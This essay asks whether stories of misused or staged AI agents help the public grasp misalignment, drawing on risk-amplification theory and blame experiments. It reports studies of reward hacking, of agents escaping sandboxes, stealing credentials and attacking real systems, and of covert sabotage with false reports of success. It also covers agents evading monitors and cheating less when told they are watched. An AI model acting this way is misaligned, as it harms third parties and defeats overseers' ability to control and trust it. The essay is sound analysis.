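# Do staged or deliberately misused AI agents help or harm public understanding of misalignment?

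## The question, and the difference between misuse and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Since 2023 the press has carried many stories about agents that did serious harm, or tried to. In some, a person had told the agent to do the harm, and in others, researchers had set up the scenario to see what the agent would do. AI safety researchers also worry about misalignment, in which training leads a system to pursue goals, or act in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. People disagree about whether the well-known stories help the public understand misalignment or lead them to blame bad actors instead.

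Two invented cases show the difference. Marta tells her agent to break into accounts at a bank and send her the money, and it does. Paul tells his agent to earn him some money quickly and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent breaks into accounts at the same bank and sends him the money. The bank loses the same sum in both cases, and its security logs may look similar. Marta's theft is misuse because a person directed an AI system to do harm. Paul's is misalignment because the agent chose to steal when neither he nor the developer wanted it to.

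*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment in much the same way, by which party has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes are a separate category, in which a system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include a bias that the model picked up in training and follows as if by instinct. Paul's agent had to get past the bank's protections, so ignorance is a poor explanation of what it did.

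### How training produces behaviour nobody requested

Paul's case is harder to explain. A developer wants an agent that does useful work, but no training program can score "useful work" directly. The developer therefore scores something related, such as whether the agent's code passes a set of tests or whether users rate its answers highly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such measures as proxies for what people really care about. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to be more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts.

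The training procedure responds only to the score. If one attempt passes the tests by solving the problem and another passes by tampering with the tests, training strengthens both. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The early examples Rogero lists include a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

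A habit learned this way can also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, though no user had asked for this. OpenAI's staff traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which the company had trained with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". Use of the word also rose by nearly the same proportion in test answers given without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. Some of the model's own answers containing "goblin" were later included in training as examples to copy.

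The same sequence can end in something much worse than goblins. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat. In later simulations it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' infrastructure to get an answer key. The original model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model behaved well when no grader was in view, so ordinary checks would have had trouble finding the problem. Qi and colleagues left the loopholes in on purpose, so their experiment shows that learning to cheat in training can lead to attacks, but not how often this happens in normal training.

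Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran leading models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Every model faced the same tasks, so a gap this large must come from the systems and how their makers trained them, not from a malicious user.

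An obvious response is to punish cheating during training. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why that may not be enough. A simplified version of the argument needs four numbers. Let *h* be the chance that the agent succeeds while keeping to the safety rules, *b* the chance that it succeeds by breaking them, *d* the chance that a monitor catches the breach, and *c* the penalty, counted in units where success is worth 1. Training then favours breaking the rules whenever

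*b* − *d* × *c* > *h*.

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time when it keeps the rules and 90% of the time when it breaks them. A success is worth 1, the monitor catches one breach in five, and the penalty for being caught is 2. Breaking the rules then earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 for keeping them. Doubling the penalty to 4 lowers the average for breaking the rules to 0.1, so keeping them earns more. But further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. If the monitor now catches only one breach in ten, breaking the rules earns 0.5 again. Baum adds that separate training in good conduct may not help either, because an agent that can tell this training from real tasks can learn to obey only during the training.

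### Objections to the distinction

Some researchers would rather drop the pair of terms. Richard Ngo argued in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, that the distinction belonged to a time when AI systems were tools. To misuse an agent is to tell it to do something on its own, and from then on events look the same as they would if nobody had told it. The defences overlap too, since a company needs much the same infrastructure to watch its users for abuse as to watch its models for misbehaviour. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, objects that the usual labels depend on who wanted the bad outcome. In a scenario she thinks likely, AI gives some people what they want at the expense of resources that they do not own or care about. Those people are hardly villains, and the AI is doing what they asked.

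Ngo is right about much of the engineering, but actual models can pose one of the two dangers without the other. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The team then compared the insecure-code model with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with harmful requests but showed no such general misbehaviour, while the insecure-code model typically still refused harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to some innocent questions. A model can therefore be useful to Marta without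 being dangerous to Paul, and the other way round.

The first step, which Ngo would set aside, is what matters for public understanding, because catching Marta solves the problem if she asked for the theft but not if nobody did.

### Sorting the stories

Real events are seldom as clear-cut as the two thefts, but four questions help classify them. Who chose the goal? Who chose the means? Did someone stage the event? Did the audience learn that it was staged?

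The questions about goal and means come from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Carro and Lagnado gave experimental participants bank-hacking stories much like Marta's and Paul's, with three levels of AI agency. At low agency, the human sets both the goal and the means. At medium agency, the human sets the goal and the AI finds the means. At high agency, the AI sets both.

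Staging matters because a model may act differently in a scene that it can recognise as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) describes a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. With the previous version of the model, the line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Disclosure matters because a reader who does not know that researchers wrote the scene will take it for a real event.

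| Case | Who chose the goal | Who chose the means | Arranged scene? | Audience told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's theft | User | User, with details left to the agent | No | Nothing to disclose |
| Paul's theft | User, and the goal was harmless | Agent | No | Nothing to disclose |
| Simulated fraud | Fictional user | Fictional user and agent | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated sabotage | Agent, inside a written backstory | Agent | Yes | Yes |
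| Security exercises that reached real systems | Testers | Agent | Yes, but with real victims | Yes, and the explanation later changed |

Malicious-user incidents, publicised events in which a person gave an agent a harmful goal or instructions, belong near Marta's theft. The best-known example is ChaosGPT, an agent whose operator told it in 2023 to destroy humanity, though the agent had to find the means itself. Staged demonstrations, scenes that researchers or others arrange to show what an AI system might do, can fall almost anywhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports both simulations in the table and states that neither was a real-world incident. The fraud scene produced both a case of misuse and a case of an agent defying its user. In it, a fictional company founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 deletes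 the record of the payment at his request. In another, it warns his investors after he has told it to stop.

In the sabotage scene, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has orders to run a training job, but it secretly replaces a key file with zeros and reports success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. Nobody told Gemini to sabotage anything, but the backstory included a record of Gemini objecting to the experiment and a manager overruling the objection. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for scenes that would produce failures. A sceptical reader can therefore say that the researchers supplied the motive. That is a fair objection to using the result to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in practice, but a weaker objection to concluding that a model is capable of it.

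The table's last row concerns four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Testers had told Claude models to attack a fictional target in a simulation that was meant to have no internet access. A configuration error left the internet open, and the models got into real organisations' systems. In July the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation it withdrew that account and now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Because people had asked for an attack, but not on real systems, a newspaper could fairly have reported the incidents as either misuse or misalignment.

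### The misattribution hypothesis and its rival

To misattribute a harm is to assign it to the wrong cause, in this case by blaming a bad actor for something that training produced, or the reverse. Blaming Marta for her theft is not misattribution, because she did it. The misattribution hypothesis is that encountering a prominent malicious-user incident or staged demonstration makes people more likely to explain a later harm like Paul's by somebody's bad intentions. After a staged demonstration, the person they suspect may be the researcher who wrote the script.

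Some people in the field expect misuse stories to confuse the public about what causes AI systems to do harm. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, argues that the word "misuse" makes people think of a supervillain or an extremist, and that this picture misleads the whole discussion. The post offers no measurements to support this impression. The public's understanding would be unclear even without such stories. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, notes that people often use "misalignment" for quite different kinds of behaviour, including ordinary errors. The hypothesis is therefore supported only if people who saw a misuse story get the cause wrong more often than similar people who never saw one.

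The rival hypothesis is that a vivid story of misuse makes people more willing to believe that agents can be dangerous. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot that writes poems will not take Paul's case seriously, because the theft sounds impossible. Marta's case shows that such a theft is possible. Under the social amplification of risk framework, a 1988 account of how media and institutions strengthen or weaken perceived risks, her theft would serve as a signal of a wider danger.

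Both effects could occur in the same person, who might become more convinced that agents can rob banks and also that a criminal must have directed any agent that does. A question about how dangerous AI is would measure only the first belief. To test the misattribution hypothesis, a researcher has to describe a harm that no user requested and ask people what caused it.

### Worry, cause and remedy

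Discussions of public opinion often conflate three effects a story might have: making people more worried, giving them a more accurate account of the cause, and leading them to support a remedy that fits the cause. A story can have one of these effects without the others. After reading about Marta, a voter may become very worried and call for identity checks on everyone who uses an agent. Those checks might have stopped Marta, but they would not have helped in Paul's case, because he was an honest customer and would have passed them.

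Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment largely because the remedies differ. Against misuse, they recommend keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors through security, restricted access and models that refuse harmful requests. Against misalignment, they recommend better supervision during training, and controls that limit the damage if the model is still misaligned. OpenAI dealt with its goblins by removing the reward that favoured them and filtering the training data. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), an article in *TIME*, describes a study that similarly discourages models from cheating by changing how developers train them. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring against both dangers, as Ngo's argument would predict, so a public that wrongly blamed a crook for Paul's theft might still support it. A mistake about the cause therefore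 does the most damage when the remedy is to change the training.

A person can understand both thefts and still reasonably fear misuse more than misalignment, because they think there are more people like Marta than agents like Paul's, or that those people will do more damage. Specialists take both dangers seriously. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AI of general, human-like ability would pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned AI of the same ability would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They add that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse worse, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. On that view, the public would be right to grow more afraid of misuse as alignment improved.

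## How an event becomes a public signal of risk

Most people would read about Marta's theft or Paul's in a newspaper, whose reporter heard about it from the police, who heard about it from the bank. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how a danger changes as people pass on news of it in this way. It proposes the social amplification of risk framework (SARF) to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while some that are well documented as deadly cause very little.

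Risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, a 1-in-100 chance of killing 10 people is the same as a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000, because each averages 0.1 deaths. Most people see a difference between the two, and they also care whether they took a risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and whether they can do anything about it. Kasperson and colleagues regard some of these concerns as legitimate, and they think a measure that leaves them out is too narrow to be the main guide for policy.

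### From the event to its ripple effects

SARF uses an idea from communications theory, in which a signal passes through several transmitters on its way to a receiver. Each transmitter strengthens some parts of the message, weakens or deletes others, and sends on a new message.

Suppose the bank in Paul's case finds the money missing the next morning. Its security staff see that an AI agent broke in, and they assume a criminal sent it. The police repeat this in a press release. A newspaper runs the story with a stock photo of a man in a hood, and a reader tells her brother that gangs are now robbing banks with AI. None of these people has lied, but their accounts all leave out Paul's honest request.

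Kasperson and colleagues call each of these people and organisations an amplification station. Their list also includes scientists who assess a hazard, activist groups, opinion leaders, public agencies and anyone who receives the message. In their framework, a reader takes in only a fraction of the story and uses mental shortcuts to work out what it means. She attaches values to it, perhaps deciding that the bank was careless. She then compares her view with those of friends and colleagues, decides how to respond, and closes her account, for example, or does nothing.

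Four features of the information affect how strongly she reacts. A large volume of coverage can raise concern even when the coverage is accurate. Disputes between experts lead people to doubt that anyone understands the hazard. The other two features are drama and symbols, such as the man in the hood. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing a symbol may be the most powerful way to change a message.

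The selection can start before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide used on soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air, but it concentrated on food and water because the public was very worried about their contamination. People therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. The bank's security staff could have a similar influence in Paul's case, because every later station would build on their guess about a criminal.

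People's responses have further consequences, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The ripples can include lost sales, new regulations, higher insurance costs and distrust of similar technologies. In one of their examples, Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese and ordered 200 tons of it burned. Rival French producers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. In the same way, an AI company whose agents had never stolen anything could lose customers after Paul's theft.

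SARF also covers attenuation, in which stations weaken a signal or fail to pass it on. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the highly carcinogenic aflatoxins found in some peanut butter. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could attend to every hazard they meet in a day, but it can also leave people unprotected.

Whether an event gets coverage depends partly on what else is in the news. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and identified 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk coverage. When COVID-19 dominated the news, coverage of other risks shrank. An AI incident might therefore get little attention simply because it happened in a busy week. Other incidents will be too dull to report. Few editors would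 print a story like the Gray Swan scenario described earlier, in which an agent deleted a file that another team was using and kept quiet about it, even though it is a fair example of misalignment.

### Signal value and Three Mile Island

An event has high signal value if people take it as a sign of a new or uncontrolled danger, regardless of how much damage it did. Kasperson and colleagues draw on a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who was also a member of their team. In their example, a train crash may kill many people but cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains work and crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may harm nobody and still alarm a whole country, if people conclude that the operators do not understand the reactor and that worse accidents will follow.

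Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor released some radioactivity, which was unlikely to kill anyone. During the accident, the media reported that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor. The volume of coverage was huge, and Kasperson and colleagues cite an analyst who argued that the coverage shaped the issues as well as reporting them.

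The consequences were far larger than the physical damage. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Governments tightened their rules, reactors around the world ran less, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. Kasperson and colleagues think it may also have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. Some of the response may have added to the physical danger, because operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

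Nobody set out to damage the reactor at Three Mile Island, yet the accident became a powerful signal of risk. This is evidence against the claim that the public notices only bad actors. But nuclear power already had a frightening image, the mushroom cloud, so this accident may have become a signal more easily than others would.

An event can have high signal value even if it causes no harm. Kasperson and colleagues list examples and the message people may take from each. A report that certain chemicals are depleting the ozone layer suggests that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared. If an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that the managers are hiding something. A scientific dispute over a health study suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard. Staged demonstrations with AI agents resemble the ozone report, since researchers announce a danger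 before it has hurt anyone. When Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of how its models got into real organisations' systems, the public could have inferred, as from a scientific dispute, that even the people who built the models had misunderstood what happened.

Experiments support the idea that people judge a hazard partly by its managers. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) showed readers invented news stories about a government agency dealing with a local hazard. In two experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the stories described distrust and controversy at public meetings than when the meetings were calm, although the risk information was the same. Coverage of an AI company's evasive press conference might therefore make people more afraid of its agents without helping them understand why the agents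 misbehaved.

### Do vivid stories change what people believe?

SARF assumes that dramatic events are memorable and make people feel more in danger. Much of the support for this comes from research on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 39 names, such as one with 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. They asked 99 listeners whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could remember, and on average they recalled about 12 famous people but only about 8 of the others.

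The experiment concerns names heard a few minutes earlier, and Tversky and Kahneman extended it to world events by argument rather than experiment. They suggested that seeing an overturned car by the road makes an accident seem more likely for a while, and that a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war does the same for nuclear war. They added that one compelling scenario may stop people from thinking of others. They also quoted research on flood plains, where managers treated the worst recent flood as the limit of what they needed to worry about. By analogy, someone who has heard only of agents that criminals sent may find it hard to imagine an agent that decides to steal on its own.

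A few years later, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, which covered 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes and chose the more common one. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

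In another experiment, the researchers told people how many Americans died each year in motor accidents and asked them to estimate the figures for other causes of death. On average, people estimated about 8,400 deaths from homicide and 10,700 from stroke, as if the two were almost equally common. The true figures were about 18,900 and 209,100. Telling people about the likely sources of bias did not help them correct their answers.

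Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers influenced how people judged risks, so they went through 184 days of their local paper in Eugene, Oregon. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people. It reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller comparison in 1979. As quoted by the web project *Charting Death*, they found that newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those on deaths from disease and accidents. By Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, disease killed about 90 times as many people as homicide. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that chronic disease accounts for 70% of American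 deaths but still gets less coverage than homicide and terrorism.

For decades, textbook writers concluded from these findings that the news distorts people's sense of what is likely to kill them. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested that conclusion and found support for only half of it. He searched 816 articles for replications of the 1978 work and found two that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. He analysed these together with the original American data, comparing each cause of death's rank in the news, its rank in people's estimates and its true rank.

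The news exaggerated dramatic causes of death. The combined data were about 2,400 times as likely if drama affected coverage as if it did not. The original American participants also tended to overrate dramatic causes in their estimates, but the German and Swiss participants did not. The three sets of estimates combined were about seven times as likely if drama had no effect as if it had one. The number of people in their own social circle whom participants could remember dying of each cause did predict their estimates. Pachur infers that people consider where an example came from and may discount the ones they know only from the media.

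This casts some doubt on the misattribution hypothesis, which requires people to apply what they learned from a prominent story to the next case. But people can draw on deaths among those they know when they judge causes of death, and they have little besides the news to go on when they judge serious AI incidents. Pachur also limits his conclusion to estimates of frequency, and accepts that the media may still affect how worried people are and what harms they think a technology could do. The misattribution hypothesis concerns a belief about causes, which none of these studies measured.

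### When somebody meant to do harm

The difference between Marta's theft and Paul's is that Marta wanted the bank robbed. People tend to judge intentional harm as worse than accidental harm, which Cushman's (2015) review of research on moral judgment describes as one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. This tendency is not irrational. Most legal systems treat murder as worse than a fatal mistake, even though someone dies in both cases.

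The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether people think a deliberate act does more damage than an accidental one even when the damage is the same. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that one of their studies had 80 participants. The participants read about the head of a profit-sharing company who made a bad investment that cost his employees part of their pay. According to The Huffington Post, some participants learned that he had done it on purpose and others that he had made an innocent mistake. Those who thought it was deliberate considered the pay cut worse, although the employees had lost the same amount.

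Their paper, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), reports that the effect also appeared when participants estimated the harm in money, and persisted when the researchers paid them to be accurate. The effect seems to come from the desire to blame someone, which accounted for all of it in their statistical analysis. Other researchers had usually inferred this desire from people's judgments, so Ames and Fiske later developed ways to measure it directly, which they describe in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*.

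Ames and Fiske think the effect influences government spending. In remarks quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, they argue that policymakers sometimes give too much to preventing murder and terrorism and too little to problems such as malnutrition and global warming. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* puts American deaths from terrorism in 2023 at 16, while heart disease accounted for 29% of the total. This comparison is weaker evidence of overspending than it looks, because a terrorist who survives may try again and may adapt to whatever defences he meets, so one attack can be a reason to expect more.

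That reason for taking deliberate harm more seriously applies unusually well to Paul's agent. We learn little about other company heads from one company head's innocent mistake. But a reader who treats Paul's case as an accident would miss that copies of the model behind his agent may be working for many other customers, and that training affected those copies in the same way as his.

### What the theories predict for the two thefts

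The research leads to different expectations for a story with a villain and a story without one. The table assumes that the public learns the true cause in both cases.

| Finding | Marta's theft | Paul's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Signal value | Weaker signal about AI, because people are used to criminals adopting new tools | Stronger signal, because an honest customer's agent chose to steal |
| News preference for dramatic harms | More coverage, because the story has a culprit and a motive | Less coverage, unless its novelty makes up for the lack of a culprit |
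| Availability | Agents that criminals send become easier to imagine | Agents that steal on their own become easier to imagine |
| Exaggeration of intended harm | The loss seems larger | The loss seems smaller, unless people think the agent meant harm |

Together, these entries suggest that Marta's story would reach more people and upset them more, but Paul's would do more to change the minds of those who heard it. The entry on news coverage is the least certain. It relies on counts that compare homicide with suicide and disease, and newspapers have other reasons to say little about suicide. An agent that robbed a bank without instructions might also make the front page simply because it was the first to do so.

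The order in which people hear the stories also matters, and availability could support either the misattribution hypothesis or its rival. Hearing about Marta first makes it easier to imagine an agent robbing a bank, but it also gives people a ready explanation, which may keep them from thinking of another. Tversky and Kahneman expected one scenario to block others mainly when the others led to a different outcome. The two thefts have the same outcome and differ only in cause, so their argument gives the misattribution hypothesis only weak support.

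All of this changes if the public never learns of Paul's part. If the bank blames a gang, readers will take his case for another one like Marta's, and it will lose its value as a warning about training. They would be wrong about the cause because they drew a sensible conclusion from a bad report, not because they were biased. To separate this kind of error from the effect of an earlier story, an experiment has to tell every participant the same facts.

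SARF implies that experts who publicly criticize a staged demonstration may increase fear of the hazard it depicts. Suppose researchers announce that a model sabotaged its user in a simulation, and other experts reply that the scenario was contrived. Kasperson and colleagues argue that a dispute between experts makes the public less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and that people who already fear it will probably fear it more.

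Experiments on blame have directly tested whether people think an AI agent can intend harm, which matters a great deal for the last row of the table.

### SARF and public discussion of AI

The public had a frightening picture of AI well before any agent did serious damage. Researchers who applied SARF to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 found that people mostly associated the risks of AI with existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. This association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. No disaster had occurred, and the main cause was public warnings by experts and other prominent figures. In December 2014, for example, the BBC reported physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. The ripple effects included new research institutes and companies, and attention from the White House.

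In SARF's terms, experts were the most important stations, and they amplified a danger before it had produced an event. They largely spread fear of what AI itself might do. Many people who read about a malicious user in 2023 therefore already knew a story in which the machine was the threat, and this may have made them less likely to look for a human culprit. However, the Twitter data end in 2018, before people could use anything like today's agents, and Twitter's users were never representative of the public.

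In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) studied Korean news about generative AI from the period when chatbots became popular. They collected 56,468 articles from 115 outlets, published between January 2023 and June 2024 on Naver, Korea's largest news portal, and the best-liked comments on each article, 68,393 in all. They then used a language model to sort the articles and comments into topics.

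The interests of journalists and readers only partly overlapped. The biggest topics in the articles were business uses of AI, robots, and the fortunes of Korean chipmakers. The biggest topic in the comments was short selling, including of Korean chipmakers' shares. Commenters also discussed video game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news, none of which was a leading topic in the articles. One commenter compared ChatGPT to the film *The Terminator* and predicted that machines would keep humans as servants. Kim and Jung conclude that the news media had only limited influence on what the public saw as the risks of AI.

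They then measured how closely the wording of the articles and comments matched descriptions of 22 risks from earlier research. Cybersecurity was the closest match for the articles, with a similarity of 0.576 (1 is a perfect match), and misuse was the closest for the comments, with 0.507. Kim and Jung's description of misuse refers to plagiarism, cheating and unequal access to the technology. It does not cover someone like Marta, so the result is not proof that the public worries about bad actors. Misalignment is not one of the 22 risks. The nearest entry is governance, which includes problems with human control over AI behaviour, and it came fourth for the articles (0.510) and third for the comments (0.492).

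The scores are also close together, and they measure similarity of wording, not concern. Kim and Jung point out that commenters were responding to subjects editors had already chosen. Their results still give some reason to doubt that people simply absorb the media's account of AI risk. But they don't show whom those people would blame for a theft like Paul's, and polls are a better guide to current levels of fear.

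### Can SARF be wrong?

Critics often complain that SARF can explain any outcome after the fact. If Paul's theft causes an outcry, one can say that it had high signal value, and if nobody cares, one can say that the stations attenuated it. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers have long wanted plain criteria for deciding whether amplification has taken place, and Kim and Jung write that the framework provides no way of measuring amplification. Kasperson and colleagues, who originated SARF, called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a mature theory would be able to predict how the public responds to a new risk.

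The best defence of SARF is that it is a map of the process, and researchers can test its individual parts. Sandman and colleagues did this with invented news stories, and Pachur did it for the link between coverage and people's estimates. Bryce and colleagues tried to meet the demand for criteria by counting an event as amplified only if it stands out from the ordinary run of risk news. This defence works, but it means that the framework isn't refuted when a part fails its test, as the link between dramatic coverage and estimates of deaths did in Germany and Switzerland. The framework therefore deserves little credit when another part passes.

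Other critics object to the word "amplification". An amplifier makes a signal louder, so the word seems to imply that each risk has a true size, which experts know and the public gets wrong. Kasperson and colleagues write that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and they argue that public reaction can correct the experts. For example, a technical assessment of Three Mile Island that counted only deaths and injuries would have left out most of the harm the accident caused.

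That position is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Radon is a case of attenuation only if it is more dangerous than people's lack of interest suggests, and judging that requires an estimate of the danger. A defender could reply that the experts' estimate is only a point of comparison and may itself be wrong. That seems reasonable for radon, where the estimates rest on a great deal of data. The reply is less helpful for AI, because specialists disagree widely about how much harm misaligned systems will do, so nobody can say whether the public's fear is too great or too small.

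The cause of an incident is easier to establish than how dangerous AI is. Investigators can often find out whether anyone told an agent to steal, though it took Anthropic two attempts. Researchers can test the misattribution hypothesis by knowing only the cause, so the result doesn't depend on the level of danger.

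## Experiments on whom people blame when an AI agent causes harm

In five online experiments, Carro and Lagnado asked British and American adults to read about a bank theft involving an AI system and judge who was responsible. The theft stayed much the same, but the researchers varied who had decided on it. This comes close to testing whether people look for a villain behind every harm. If they did, they would blame a user for his agent's theft even after learning that he had asked for nothing illegal.

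### One theft with different facts

In the first experiment, 50 people read a story in which Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options, decides that hacking bank accounts is best, and takes millions of dollars from the fictional Zonda National Bank and its clients. Participants also read that Henry had not asked the AI to commit a crime.

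Participants then rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80.4 for causing the loss and Henry 42.2. The AI also scored higher than Henry for blame (78.4 vs. 45.0) and for how well each could have foreseen the outcome (67.9 vs. 38.1). Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without the AI (16.1) and without Henry (38.3).

The AI might have scored highly only because it acted last. Psychologists have often found that people hold whoever is closest to the harm most responsible. The second experiment could test this explanation, because the AI did the hacking in every version and only the decision-maker changed. Just over 50 people read each version. In all of them, Henry wanted money for a political campaign.

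When Henry ordered the AI to break into the bank, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he asked only for money and the AI chose how to get it, they rated his blame at 49.7 and the AI's at 73.7. Ratings of causation shifted the same way, with Henry's falling from 82.0 to 50.9 and the AI's rising from 62.2 to 79.5. Acting last can't explain the shift, since the AI acted last both times. Carro and Lagnado think participants were looking for whoever had acted knowingly and free from outside control. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' written explanations referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the breaking of a norm.

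These results are evidence against a general bias towards blaming bad actors, since people who knew the facts of Paul's case mostly blamed the agent. The results also weaken the earlier prediction that Paul's theft would seem less harmful than Marta's because nobody intended it. Many participants seem to have thought the AI knew what it was doing. But the researchers didn't directly ask participants whether the AI had meant harm or how large the loss seemed.

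In the experiment's remaining version, Henry asks for nothing. He mentions his political plans to the AI, which concludes that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. Participants still gave Henry 49.4 for blame, about half the maximum, and gave the AI 73.2. Both scores were almost exactly the same as when Henry had asked for quick money. Some participants may want a human to answer for any harm, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Ratings of Henry varied widely, so the average hides a lot of disagreement.

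### The same act by a person and by an AI

For the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 new participants and swapped the roles. In one version, the AI tells Henry to make money by breaking into the bank, and he does. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and he decides to rob the bank. Comparing the participants' answers with those from the second experiment shows how much people blamed a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

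| What the human or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Only asked the other to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank when asked for money | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role, by 20 to 40 points. This is the best evidence in the five experiments that people lean towards blaming humans. But this bias differs from the one in the misattribution hypothesis, because the extra blame also fell on a human who had made an innocent request. People may also have sensible reasons for treating humans and AIs differently. A person can refuse an order from a chatbot, and few people would accept such an order as an excuse for robbing a bank.

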